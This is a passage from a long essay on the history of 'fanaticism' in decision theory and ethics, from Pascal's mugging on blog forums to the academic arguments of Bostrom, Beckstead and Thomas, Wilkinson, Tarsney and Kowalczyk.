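Bostrom considered the reply that the stories cancel, since for each one in which an act brings infinite good there is another in which it brings infinite bad. He rejected it for a reason similar to the one Yudkowsky had given for finite stakes. The probabilities would have to match exactly, "down to the nineteenth decimal place and beyond", although they depend on analogies, hunches and the pronouncements of authorities. An enormous sacrifice looks even worse if a hunch is all that decides in its favour.

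A more promising reply uses what Bostrom called an empirical stabilizing assumption, a factual belief that makes the infinite stakes favor ordinary morality. For example, our descendants might discover physics that lets them create infinitely many people. Ending world hunger probably makes that future more likely, and genocide probably makes it less likely. One of Bostrom's sources for this scenario was a 1979 paper by Freeman Dyson, whose later lecture on positronium gave Wilkinson the material for Dyson's Wager. Bostrom used the idea to show that concern with infinite value might be harmless in practice, while Wilkinson used it to pose a choice between pursuing such a possibility and saving a life.

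Bostrom also criticized the proposal to ignore very small probabilities. If the threshold were low enough for us to consider nuclear accidents, we would have to consider infinite worlds too, because it is reasonable to think an infinite universe is more likely than a meltdown at any particular reactor. Ignoring only the infinite worlds, a policy he called "infinity shades", distorts decisions in a subtler way. In his example, a research council must fund either an Oxford group, whose theory implies an infinite universe, or a Cambridge group, whose theory implies a finite one. Although the Oxford application is slightly stronger, a council member who follows this policy disregards every world in which the Oxford theory is true, and so has no reason to fund the Oxford group.

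Most of the paper concerns infinite goods, but Bostrom saw that finite ones cause a similar difficulty. A one-in-a-million chance of averting a catastrophe for x people will outweigh everything else if x is large enough. He thought infinite value made the problem worse because it rules out the objection, often available for finite prizes, that the chance is too small. In a footnote, he imagined a stranger offering x units of utility for a dollar, and asked whether the probability that the stranger will deliver always falls at least in proportion as x grows. Hanson's leverage penalty was designed to guarantee that it does.

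### From a comment thread to a philosophy journal

Bostrom's phrase was in use on Overcoming Bias by 2008. Yudkowsky's post *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, from August of that year, was about biologists who had wrongly expected evolution to produce humane results. Commenters applied the lesson to Pascal's mugging and asked whether they were wrong to expect a utility maximizer to behave sensibly. One of them, writing as Unknown, quoted Bostrom's passage about the million species and added that maximizing an unbounded utility function must "lead to what Nick calls fanaticism". One of the first three preprints must therefore have contained the phrase. Unknown also applied the word to finite stakes, as philosophers later did.

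A commenter called Unknown thought that human utility functions were bounded, and that this was why people ignore tiny probabilities. Carl Shulman, another commenter, replied with the bounded function 1 − 1/X, where X is the number of cheesecakes that exist. If the universe is as vast as physics suggests, X is enormous and another cheesecake adds almost nothing. But if there is a one-in-a-million chance that no cheesecakes exist and that the agent can create some, pursuing that chance is worth about a millionth of the maximum utility, far more than anything the agent can achieve in the world as it appears to be. The agent is no longer obsessed with huge prizes, but it is now obsessed with improbable theories on which the universe is almost empty. Philosophers later based formal objections to bounded utility on this same dependence on how much value exists elsewhere.

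The finite problem reached a mainstream philosophy journal in July 2009, when *Analysis* published Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging*, a three-page dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger instead asks Pascal to hand over his wallet as an investment. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal declines because he thinks the mugger is much less likely to come back with 20,000 livres than with 100.

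This is a good defense, and the mugger gets around it by claiming magical powers. He asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise at all, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Having given one probability for promises of every size, he can no longer say that a bigger promise is less believable. The remaining sums are easy:

- The wallet holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal.
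- A promise of 10 quadrillion happy days has an expected value of one day, which makes the trade exactly fair.
- A promise of 1,000 quadrillion days has an expected value of 100 days. After subtracting the cost of the wallet, Pascal expects to gain 99.

Pascal says he has begun to doubt the mathematics of infinity. The mugger assures Pascal that his own powers are finite, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

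In the dialogue, Pascal is a person, not an artificial reasoner, and there is no Solomonoff prior. He values happy days in proportion to their number, with no upper limit, no aversion to risk and no preference for having them sooner. The days on offer are his own, whereas Yudkowsky's mugger had threatened other people. This makes the case easier to escape, because people are freer to decide how much they want a long life for themselves than how much other people's lives matter. Wilkinson later avoided that escape by using many separate lives in Dyson's Wager, explaining in a footnote that some readers may think a single life can add only a limited amount of value to the world.

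In the dialogue's only footnote, Bostrom writes that various people had recently discussed related scenarios informally, and that Yudkowsky "named the problem" in a post on Overcoming Bias. He credits Yudkowsky with the name but doesn't say who thought of the case. *Pascal's Mugging*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Yudkowsky with both. The forum is a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. Neither account is obviously wrong, since Yudkowsky himself mentioned conversations about a variant in 2006.

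The philosophers and the bloggers knew each other. The Future of Humanity Institute sponsored the blog Overcoming Bias in its early years. In *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom thanked Yudkowsky, Hanson and Toby Ord alongside established philosophers such as John Broome and Peter Singer. He thanked Yudkowsky separately for discussions of another proposed fix, in which an agent evaluates the choices of everyone who makes decisions the same way it does.

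### Beckstead's thesis and the Global Priorities Institute

Nick Beckstead turned these cases into a general problem in his 2013 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University. He argued there that shaping the far future is overwhelmingly important, and long shots were an awkward challenge to that argument. If a tiny chance of an astronomically good future can justify a large sacrifice, it is hard to say where such sacrifices should stop. Amanda Askell also discussed fanaticism in her 2018 doctoral thesis at New York University, *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, which was mainly about ranking infinite worlds. Wilkinson reads both Beckstead and Askell as treating even a weak form of fanaticism as a reason to reject any moral theory that implies it.

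Beckstead's argument became widely available seven years later, in September 2020, when the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued two working papers on the subject, one by Wilkinson and one by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. According to the second paper's opening note, Beckstead drafted it from a chapter of his thesis and Thomas did most of the revision. In a recorded talk on that paper, Thomas said that the main ideas were Beckstead's.

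The institute was interested because of its work on longtermism, which Thomas called its main research theme in the same talk. Longtermism is roughly the view that the best thing to do usually depends on possible effects on the long-run future. Most of what an individual can do about that future has at best a very small probability of making a very large difference. Someone who distrusts small probabilities of large payoffs can therefore reject much of the case for longtermism without disputing any of its claims about the future.

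Wilkinson was a doctoral student at the Australian National University when he took up the subject. The institute hosted him as a visitor in early 2020, and he first developed his article there. He also acknowledges funding from an Australian research training program and from the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. He thanks Thomas and Christian Tarsney for detailed comments, while Beckstead and Thomas thank Wilkinson and Tarsney, so they were reading one another's drafts. Three of the main works on fanaticism are theirs: Wilkinson's article in *Ethics* (January 2022), Beckstead and Thomas's in *Noûs* (2024), and Tarsney's book from Cambridge University Press (2026).

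This history gives some reason for suspicion, because an institute devoted to longtermism might favor conclusions that support it. Judging by the papers, its agenda seems to have influenced the authors' choice of question more than their answers. Wilkinson defended fanaticism, but Beckstead and Thomas found serious problems on both sides, and Tarsney took an intermediate position. Thomas told his audience that recklessness especially favors longtermism, but that longtermism could be true without it. He also warned that recklessness might draw longtermists toward long-shot bets on infinite payoffs.

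### How the word changed

Wilkinson traces the term "fanaticism" to *Infinite Ethics* and the sixth chapter of Beckstead's thesis. But Beckstead used "fanaticism" only for the claim about infinite prizes, and called the corresponding claim about finite ones "recklessness". The table shows how the use of these terms changed.

| Work | Finite prizes | Infinite prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | The fanaticism problem, in a milder form | The fanaticism problem |
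| Beckstead's thesis | Recklessness | Fanaticism |
| Beckstead and Thomas | Recklessness | Infinity obsession |
| Wilkinson | Fanaticism | A consequence of fanaticism |

Wilkinson's definition is slightly stronger than the earlier ones, and it applies even if infinite value is impossible.

There is still some reason to prefer the older usage. In his talk, Thomas pointed out that evidence short of proof can usually make a merely reckless agent give up on a long shot. An agent that values lives in proportion to their number would sacrifice 100 lives for a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion, because the gamble saves 1,000 lives in expectation. If new evidence cuts the chance to one in a billion, the gamble saves only one life in expectation and the agent stops. An agent offered an infinite prize carries on until the chance is exactly zero. Thomas thought this agent "really is fanatical"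 in a way that the merely reckless one is not. The older usage is also closer to the ordinary meaning of "fanatical", which suggests someone whom evidence cannot move.

### Fanaticism about moral theories

The term "fanaticism" is now also applied to uncertainty about morality itself. Someone unsure which moral theory is correct might score each act under each theory, multiply each score by their confidence in that theory, and add up the results for each act. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines this rule, called maximizing expected choiceworthiness. It treats moral uncertainty the way expected value theory treats uncertainty about facts, and Baker observes that it has the same problem of fanaticism.

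Suppose a person is 99.9% confident in a theory on which keeping a promise scores 10 and breaking it scores 0, and gives the remaining 0.1% to a theory on which keeping it scores 0 and breaking it scores 1,000,000. Keeping the promise has an expected score of 9.99, and breaking it has an expected score of 1,000. To maximize expected score, the person should therefore break the promise because of a theory they are almost certain is false. Philosophers say that the extreme theory "swamps" the moderate one.

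Beckstead and Thomas identify a related but more general difficulty. If people handle moral uncertainty with expected utility, then anyone who gives any credence at all to recklessness must be reckless. Suppose that an agent with the bounded function x/(x + 1), which always takes one sure life over a 1% chance of more, has a credence of 0.001 in a theory on which utility is simply x. On a common scale, its overall utility function becomes

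U(x) = 0.001x + 0.999 × x/(x + 1).

One sure life has a utility of 0.5005. A 1% chance of N lives has a higher expected utility once N is above about 49,000. Lowering the credence in the reckless theory raises this threshold but never removes it, because that theory's term grows without limit as N increases. The agent is therefore reckless despite having adopted a bounded utility function, only because it admits that it might be mistaken.

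The calculation assumes that the two theories can share a scale, and one remedy Baker considers, normalization, adjusts that scale. In one simple version, the agent rescales each theory's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is 1. The bounded theory then contributes 0.999 in favor of the sure life and the reckless theory contributes 0.001 in favor of the gamble, so the agent chooses the sure life however large N is. But a theory now has the same influence whether the options differ trivially by its standards or by a billion lives, which removes much of the point of counting stakes.

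Baker also examines bounded value functions, non-neutral attitudes to risk, and a decision theory based on what the agent knows. Each is also a possible answer to fanaticism about ordinary facts. The worked example shows that a bound helps only if it applies to the combined function.

### Who supplied the problem

Bostrom's footnote in *Analysis* is the most direct evidence that philosophers got the problem from the forums. Philosophers who took up the mugging usually started from his dialogue. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2020) begins its abstract with Bostrom's "well-known paper", and *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) also credits Bostrom in its abstract. Neither abstract mentions Yudkowsky, and Thomas's talk mentions neither Yudkowsky nor Bostrom. Wilkinson's survey of earlier opponents of fanaticism lists Bostrom, Beckstead, Askell and several decision theorists,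 but no forum writer.

Academic convention probably explains much of this, since philosophers usually cite the journal version of an idea if there is one, but it makes the forums' role harder to see. In Russell's paper, which continues Bostrom's story, Pascal's friend Arnauld advises him to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. Karnofsky had given donors closely related advice in 2011 and also applied it to the mugging. Russell may have reached the idea independently, since it is a natural one for anyone who knows some statistics.

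Philosophers also reached the problem independently of online forums. Bostrom presented drafts of *Infinite Ethics* at a philosophy conference in Canterbury in July 2004 and at an Oxford seminar in February 2005, before Overcoming Bias existed. However, the earliest firm date for the passage on fanaticism is 2008. *Infinite Ethics* cites a 1979 defense of ignoring small probabilities, a 1984 criticism of it, and a 2004 paper by Harris Nover and Alan Hájek on the Pasadena game, a gamble whose expected value depends on the order in which one adds up its outcomes.

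Hájek continued this work on expectations in a 2014 article in *Mind*, and Wilkinson counts him among the few philosophers who had accepted fanatical verdicts. Nicholas Smith proposed ignoring small probabilities in the same journal that year. Yoaav Isaacs published a reply to Smith in 2016, and Bradley Monton defended a view similar to Smith's in 2019. This exchange grew out of the St. Petersburg paradox and did not depend on Pascal's mugging.

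The debate was slightly different, though. Wilkinson notes that Smith mainly wanted to avoid odd verdicts in the St. Petersburg and Pasadena games, which have infinitely many outcomes. On Smith's preferred reading of the proposal, the threshold for a gamble with finitely many outcomes is always below the probability of the least likely one, so the agent ignores none of them. An agent following that rule could still pay the mugger.

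The academic work on fanaticism most likely grew out of several separate discussions. Philosophers took the finite mugging and its name from the forums, while the term "fanaticism" came from Bostrom's work on infinite worlds. Decision theorists such as Hájek and Smith contributed a separate debate about expectations and small probabilities. Beckstead connected the problem to the long-term future, which gave people a practical reason to study it. Wilkinson's article combines these discussions, as reflected in his thanks to Hájek, who teaches at the Australian National University, and to Thomas, Tarsney and the institute at Oxford.

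### Back to the forums

Wilkinson's definition and argument soon moved from academic work to the Effective Altruism Forum, the kind of site where the mugging had started. A reader there asked, in *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, what a convinced fanatic should say about the wager and the mugging. One commenter accepted Pascal's wager in the moral case but thought the mugging was probably avoidable, because it requires another agent acting strategically to get something. This answer doesn't cover people who talk themselves into the same predicament with no mugger present, a weakness the commenters of 2007 had already found.

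Someone posted the abstract of Dylan Balfour's "Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again" on the forum, but nobody commented, even though its subject was close to the forum's own concerns. Balfour's mugger exploits a descendant of Pascal's who maximizes expected utility. Instead of magic, the mugger uses research on existential risk and realistic probabilities that everyday actions will affect humanity's future.

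Forum writers also still use the word in its older, infinite sense. The LessWrong wiki page *Infinities in ethics* applies it to moral theories that would give up everything else for a slight chance of infinite value. In *Why I'm a fanatic*, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum adopts the label with infinite value in mind. The writer regards the existence of God as one of the more plausible ways infinite value could arise, and reports that fanaticism has made them "a bit more Longtermist".

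Meanwhile, the online discussion continued. More than a hundred later posts and comments link to Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. They include proposals for ignoring small probabilities, arguments for and against bounded utility, and a November 2025 post on humanizing expected value.

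## The view that fanaticism should be accepted

Few philosophers accepted fanaticism before 2020, and most who did accepted it because expected value theory implies it. Wilkinson set out to defend it on other grounds. The newer arguments start from beliefs that someone can hold while rejecting expected value theory, perhaps because it leaves no room for caution. Examples are the beliefs that betterness is transitive and that events in ancient Egypt have no bearing on which charity to support today. Defenders of these arguments agree that fanaticism is hard to believe, but they find the alternatives less plausible.

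### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a person on their deathbed. God gives the person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Within an hour, the person has made 50,000 trades.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
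|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.905 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.368 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.000045 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

The person dies that night. Every trade looked excellent, but together they exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death.

The particular numbers do not matter. The general argument runs as follows:

1. Start with any payoff for certain.
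2. Suppose that a big enough increase in a payoff always makes up for a slight loss of probability. Then there is a better prospect with a slightly lower probability, a still better one with a probability slightly lower than that, and so on.
3. Finitely many slight losses bring the probability below any positive level. At the devil's rate, it takes about 13,800 trades to reach one in a million.
4. If betterness is transitive, the last prospect is better than the original sure payoff.

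The conclusion is recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. Anyone who rejects it must deny either transitivity or the assumption in step 2, and denying that assumption is timidity. Every theory is therefore reckless, timid or non-transitive. Changing what counts as a slight loss does not avoid this result, because the argument reaches the same conclusion through a larger number of smaller losses.

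Beckstead and Thomas endorse none of the three. They are not inclined to accept non-transitivity, which has a large literature of its own, but they say little about it. They find both recklessness and timidity implausible for many kinds of goods. They think their arguments are even stronger against timidity about suffering, which can lead a person to refuse an enormous reduction in the amount of suffering because it slightly raises the chance of suffering.

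Ordinary risk aversion does not avoid recklessness. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a cautious agent shrinks the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by the utility gained. If the agent squares the probability, a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. With an unbounded utility function, the agent will still take the gamble if the prize is large enough, though the prize must be larger than it would be without risk aversion.

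A bounded utility function avoids recklessness by making the agent timid. An agent whose utility is x/(x + 1), where x is the number of years it lives, stops after three trades, when it has a 99.7% chance of living 1,000 years. It would not give up another 0.1% of that chance for any number of additional years.

Wilkinson's first argument has the same structure. Its main premise, Minimal Trade-Offs, is that there is some fixed fraction below 1 such that multiplying any probability by it is worthwhile if the gain in return is large enough. Wilkinson considers this the least compelling of his four arguments, because denying the premise has no obvious drawback except that it is counterintuitive. Bottomley and Williamson (2024) make the same point in defense of fanaticism's opponents in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, arguing that they can simply reject the intuition. Their article came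 out in *Ethics*, which had also published Wilkinson's. Wilkinson answers other critics in his second paper on the subject, which appeared in June 2024, about six months before theirs.

On its own, this argument would end in a standoff between two intuitions. As Tarsney observes, it mainly weakens the presumption against fanaticism, since the alternatives are counterintuitive too.

### Small losses and changes of scale

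Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to respond to the idea that timidity may seem reasonable when the payoff is already enormous, because even a slight risk of losing it is serious. There is a 10% chance that a golden ticket comes up, in which case a machine saves 1,000 lives. A new design would save 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time it would fail and save only 999. The next design would save 100,000, or 998 if it failed. Each design saves ten times as many lives as the last if it works and one fewer if it fails, so each seems clearly better.

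The thousandth design saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives if it works and none if it fails. Together, the steps replace a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives with a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³. A timid theory must sometimes refuse a trade like this, so it must also refuse one of the steps. The sixth step raises the number of lives saved from 100 million to a billion if the machine works (a 9.9% chance) and lowers it from 995 to 994 if the machine fails (a 0.1% chance). An agent with the utility function x/(x + 1) refuses this step because the possible loss of one life lowers its expected utility more than the possible gain of 900 million raises it.

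Wilkinson's second argument is a dilemma about scale. Scale Independence is the principle that multiplying the value of every outcome by the same positive number never changes how two prospects rank. Bounded utility functions violate it. If saving x lives has utility x/(x + 1), a 90% chance of saving two lives is better than saving one for certain (expected utility 0.6 versus 0.5), but a 90% chance of saving 20 is worse than saving ten for certain (0.86 versus 0.91). Wilkinson thinks this reversal makes no sense for moral value, because the eleventh life saved is worth as much as the first. It would make sense for apples or dollars, which are worth less to people who already have plenty. The principle does not assume expected value theory, since maximizing the expected square root of value also satisfies it.

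Suppose that fanaticism is false because no prize at odds of one in a million is better than saving 100 lives for certain. There are then two possibilities for smaller benefits:

- **Some prize at those odds is better than a smaller sure benefit, such as saving one life.** Multiply both options by 100. The sure option now saves 100 lives, and no prize at those odds is better than that. The ranking has changed, so Scale Independence is false.
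- **No prize at those odds is better than any sure benefit, however small.** Divide the range from one in a million to certainty into tiny steps. At some step, no prize at the lower probability can be better than even a trivial benefit at the higher one. Otherwise, a series of trades like the devil's would lead from certainty to one in a million.

Buffon's rule of ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 leads to the second result. It ranks a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving one life above a 1 in 10,001 chance of saving a billion. Wilkinson finds this absurd and adds that nobody knows probabilities precisely enough to apply such a rule near its threshold.

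One reply is that fanatics are also extremely sensitive to small changes in probability, because they would give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a big enough prize, but not if that chance fell to zero. Wilkinson answers that going from impossible to possible is a difference in kind, whereas going from 1 in 10,001 to 1 in 10,000 is only a difference in degree. This seems right, and the dilemma is a strong objection to fixed thresholds, but it is a weaker one to bounded utility. People who favor a bound already think it reasonable to be more cautious with a billion lives than with one, so they have no reason to accept Scale Independence.

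### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

In 1981, Jeff McMahan raised an objection to averageism, the view that a world is better the higher the average welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. On this view, whether having a child makes the world better can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since they are part of the average. Derek Parfit made the objection well known. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a version of it even if they reject averageism.

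In a simplified example, an agent's utility is x/(x + 1), where x is the total number of happy lives in history, and everyone who lived in the past was a happy ancient Egyptian. The agent can save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The table shows how much each option adds to the agent's expected utility, in millionths.

| Happy lives in ancient Egypt | One life for certain | 1% chance of 1,000 lives |
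|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 9,990 |
| 109 | 82 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

The agent saves the one life if there were fewer than 109 happy Egyptians and takes the gamble if there were more. Above that number, saving 1,000 lives adds over 100 times as much utility as saving one, enough to outweigh the 1% chance. With no Egyptians, it would add only about twice as much. An archaeologist who revised the figure from 108 to 110 would therefore change the agent's decision, although the agent can't affect any of the Egyptians. A more realistic function would have a much higher ceiling, but the same kind of reversal would happen with larger numbers. Carl Shulman had made a similar point with his cheesecake example on Overcoming Bias in 2008.

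Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem affects every timid theory, whatever makes it timid. In their example, people can create happy lives on Earth but cannot influence another galaxy, where n happy lives may exist. In the table, N is a trillion times n, and p is a trillion times q.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the other galaxy | n | 0 | 0 |
| Lives created by the small project | 0 | n | 0 |
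| Lives created by the large project | N | 0 | 0 |

The large project offers a trillion times as many lives with a trillion times the probability, so it is obviously better. But if we count the lives in both galaxies, the small project gives a chance of p + q that n lives exist, while the large project gives a slightly lower chance, p, that n + N lives exist. Under a timid theory, for some values of n, p and q, no increase in the number of lives can make up for that slight loss of probability, so the theory cannot rank the large project higher.

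An opponent of fanaticism could try to avoid the Egyptian example by accepting what Wilkinson calls Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome never changes a ranking. The utility function 1 − e⁻ˣ has a ceiling and satisfies this principle, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome scales all the differences in utility by the same factor. But the function has no floor, so an agent that uses it is still fanatical about losses.

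Even with Background Independence, Wilkinson argues, *uncertainty* about the past causes trouble. Suppose the agent's beliefs about the total value of Egyptian history follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with much fatter tails than the normal distribution. Half of the probability lies within 100 lives' worth of value on either side of the center. Now pick any level of total value and ask how each option affects the chance of reaching it:

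- Saving one life for certain makes the difference only if the rest of history falls short of that level by one life or less.
- A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives makes the difference if history falls short by up to 1,000 lives and the gamble also succeeds.

Because the agent's beliefs about history are so spread out, the gamble raises the chance of reaching any given level of value more than the sure option does. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the sure option. Anyone who accepts stochastic dominance must take the gamble, even if they would save the one life for certain if they knew the facts about Egypt.

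Wilkinson's fourth argument, the Indology objection, concerns the same uncertainty about the Indus Valley Civilization, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE. Historians know less about it than about Egypt. Suppose years of excavation would reveal exactly how much value its history contained. By Background Independence, the agent knows it will prefer the sure life whatever the excavation finds. Before the excavation, stochastic dominance requires it to prefer the gamble. It must either do years of pointless digging or act on a ranking it knows it would reject if it learned more. Wilkinson considers this deeply irrational, and worse than anything fanaticism implies.

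Both arguments require the right kind of uncertainty. A commenter on *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager* found only this part of Wilkinson's case compelling, and pointed out that it depends on a person's precise beliefs about the background. This dependence limits how often the conflict arises in practice, but it is a weaker defense for a theory that is supposed to hold for any beliefs a rational agent might have.

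### Russell's objection and Wilkinson's answer

A more damaging reply is that fanatics violate the same principles. The general principle behind the argument from distant galaxies is Separability, on which adding the same unaffected background to two prospects never changes their ranking. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that Separability is inconsistent with fanaticism, given stochastic dominance.

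Wilkinson uses a coin toss to explain the problem. An agent can choose to receive a St. Petersburg gamble if the coin lands heads or the same gamble if it lands tails, and the two options are equally good. Now suppose a distant part of the world already gets an identical payoff if the coin lands heads. Choosing heads would double that payoff but leave nothing if the coin lands tails, while choosing tails guarantees one payoff either way. With these particular prizes, tails stochastically dominates heads, so the distant payoff has changed the ranking.

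The Indology objection has a similar weakness. A fanatic must prefer certain gambles to every possible outcome of those gambles. If two such gambles have the same odds and prizes but are independent of each other, they are equally good. Yet the fanatic knows that, whatever the outcome of the first, they would then prefer the second. So fanatics also have to reject a ranking that they know they would adopt after learning more. Russell finds the situation unstable, because the general principles count against fanaticism while restricted versions of them support it, and he says he does not know which side is right.

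In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson concedes that the argument from unrestricted Separability fails. He considers restricting the principle to backgrounds with finitely many possible values, but this would let today's decisions depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played the St. Petersburg game. He instead proposes applying the principle only when the background is probabilistically independent of the options. This excludes the coin example, in which one coin determines both the agent's payoff and the background, but still covers ancient Egypt, whose history is unrelated to whether a charity succeeds today. With the Cauchy uncertainty described above, the gamble plus the background dominates the sure life plus the background. The restricted principle then implies that the gamble is also better on its own, as fanaticism requires.

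This is a good answer, because independence is close to what people have in mind when they say that ancient Egypt is irrelevant. But the same reasoning works for any two options with different expected values, so the new principle, together with stochastic dominance, implies almost everything in expected value theory. Anyone who accepts fanaticism because of this argument therefore can't remain averse to risk. This doesn't trouble Wilkinson, because he had already concluded in his earlier article that people who have to accept fanaticism might as well accept expected value theory too.

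The principle is also difficult to justify. Wilkinson considers deriving it from the sure-thing principle, which says that one option is better than another overall if it is better on every possible answer to some question. The general sure-thing principle is inconsistent with fanaticism, for the reason just given about independent gambles. Wilkinson therefore considers a weaker version, limited to cases in which every answer leaves the agent with the same two options, shifted by a fixed amount. People who already find fanaticism plausible can accept this restriction, but their opponents may reasonably suspect that its main attraction is avoiding the contradiction.

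### The argument from Anteriority

Tarsney's 2026 book sets out an argument that he finds more compelling than the one based on small trades, though it does not convince him in the end. It starts from the idea that morality is about individuals. Two prospects are equally good if they give every possible person the same chances of the same kinds of life, including the same chance of never existing. Philosophers call this principle Anteriority.

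Suppose that the alternative is some good outcome for certain, and that the long shot has a 1% chance of success. The argument then has four steps:

1. Start with a poor outcome, and add enough happy people to make it better than the sure good. Call the number required n. The argument assumes that some such number always exists.
2. Consider a prospect with 100 equally likely states. In each, the poor outcome occurs together with a different group of n happy people. Every possible result is better than the sure good, so this prospect is better too.
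3. Rearrange the groups so that all 100 exist in the same state, and none exist in the other 99. Each possible person still has a 1% chance of the same happy life. By Anteriority, the new prospect is exactly as good as the old one.
4. By transitivity, a 1% chance of 100n happy people, with the poor outcome otherwise, is better than the sure good.

With four groups instead of 100, the rearrangement looks like this:

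| State (25% each) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Group A | Groups A, B, C and D |
| 2 | Group B | nobody |
| 3 | Group C | nobody |
| 4 | Group D | nobody |

A guaranteed improvement has become a very unlikely one, although no individual's prospects have changed. A probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ requires only 10¹⁰⁰ groups. The argument does not rely on multiplying values by probabilities, or even on measuring value in numbers. The assumption in step 1 is compatible with total utilitarianism, views that give priority to the worse off, and even some views on which each additional person adds less value than the last. It rules out the views that populations of different sizes are never comparable and that no amount of happiness can outweigh certain kinds of suffering.

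Tarsney rejects Anteriority partly because it leads to contradictions in cases with infinitely many outcomes, but he has several other reasons. To apply the principle, we have to say which person in one possible future is the same individual as a person in another, and he doubts that any fact about this is deep enough to matter morally. He agrees that individuals are what ultimately matter, but thinks we should work out how good each outcome is for the people in it and then compare the outcomes as wholes.

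Tarsney also gives a counterexample to Anteriority. A black hole will wipe out life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity can build one spacecraft to carry a few survivors to another star. Which of two possible designs works depends on which of two equally likely physical theories is true. If Design 1 works, the universe is so vast that it almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations. If Design 2 works, the universe is relatively small and probably has no other intelligent life. Everyone's chances are the same under both designs, so Anteriority ranks them equally. Tarsney thinks it is reasonable to prefer Design 2, because intelligent life would then be very likely to survive somewhere.

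This judgment is plausible, but it means caring about civilizations that humanity will never meet or affect, and the arguments about Egypt and distant galaxies are meant to show that such concern is absurd. Anyone who shares the judgment has a reason to reject unrestricted Separability as well as Anteriority. The example doesn't count against Wilkinson's restricted principle, because the existence of the other civilizations is correlated with which spacecraft works.

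### Two islands and one boat

Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, gives a related argument that does not require creating anyone. A volcano threatens two islands, and the captain of the only rescue boat can head for just one. The boat is certain to reach the small island, which has one person on it. The large island has four people, but the sea has only a one-in-three chance of being calm enough for the boat to get there.

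Suppose the captain has a list of the five people but does not know who is on which island, and every arrangement is equally likely. If the boat heads for the small island, each person's chance of rescue is 1/5, or 3/15. If it heads for the large island, each person's chance is 4/5 × 1/3, or 4/15. Heading for the large island gives everyone a better chance of survival, so it seems better. Learning who is on which island should make no difference, because it does not matter morally which of the five people the captain saves. So heading for the large island is better in the original case too.

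In general, if there are n people on the small island, m on the large one, and a probability p of reaching the large one, everyone has a better chance with the large island whenever pm is greater than n. For any n and any positive p, a big enough m makes this true, which is fanaticism about rescues.

The argument is compatible with many views that seem to conflict with fanaticism. It allows individuals to ignore small probabilities when they weigh a chance of one good against another, because it requires only that they prefer a greater chance of survival to a smaller one. Kowalczyk shows that the premises are consistent even with a highly risk-averse moral view on which no benefit to any number of better-off people can justify a loss to someone worse off. The argument also works if the captain has only a range of probabilities for reaching the large island, as long as the range does not extend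 down to zero. Its conclusion is about which option is better, and Kowalczyk notes that the corresponding argument about what the captain *ought* to do would be less secure.

Opponents can still reject the claim that a better chance for everyone is always better overall. Suppose two million people are on the large island and one is on the small island, and the captain has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the large one. If nobody knows who is where, going to the large island doubles everyone's chance of rescue, from 1 in 2,000,001 to 2 in 2,000,001. But it also means that all of them will almost certainly die, when the captain could have been sure of saving one. Someone who wants to make sure that at least one person survives will choose the small island. Yet all 2,000,001 people would have reason to ask the captain not to, and it is hard to say on whose behalf the captain would be refusing.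 That makes this argument harder to resist than the one about merely possible people. Tarsney's doubts about identifying individuals across possible futures are also less persuasive here, since everyone involved is already alive.

### Whether the intuition against fanaticism is evidence

Many people still find fanaticism incredible after hearing these arguments. Wilkinson thinks they should give that reaction little weight, because intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These studies show that people often treat small risks as zero. They are weaker evidence against the judgment of someone who understands exactly how small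 10⁻¹⁰⁰ is and still prefers to save a life for certain.

Kowalczyk offers a more charitable explanation. Suppose a reliable expert tells a donor that a small gift has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The gift then saves 1.25 lives in expectation, which is slightly better than saving one for certain. But if the expert's probability could be off by as little as 1 in 100 quadrillion, the true figure could be from 0.25 to 2.25 lives. The donor should therefore be very unsure which option is better, even if fanaticism is true.

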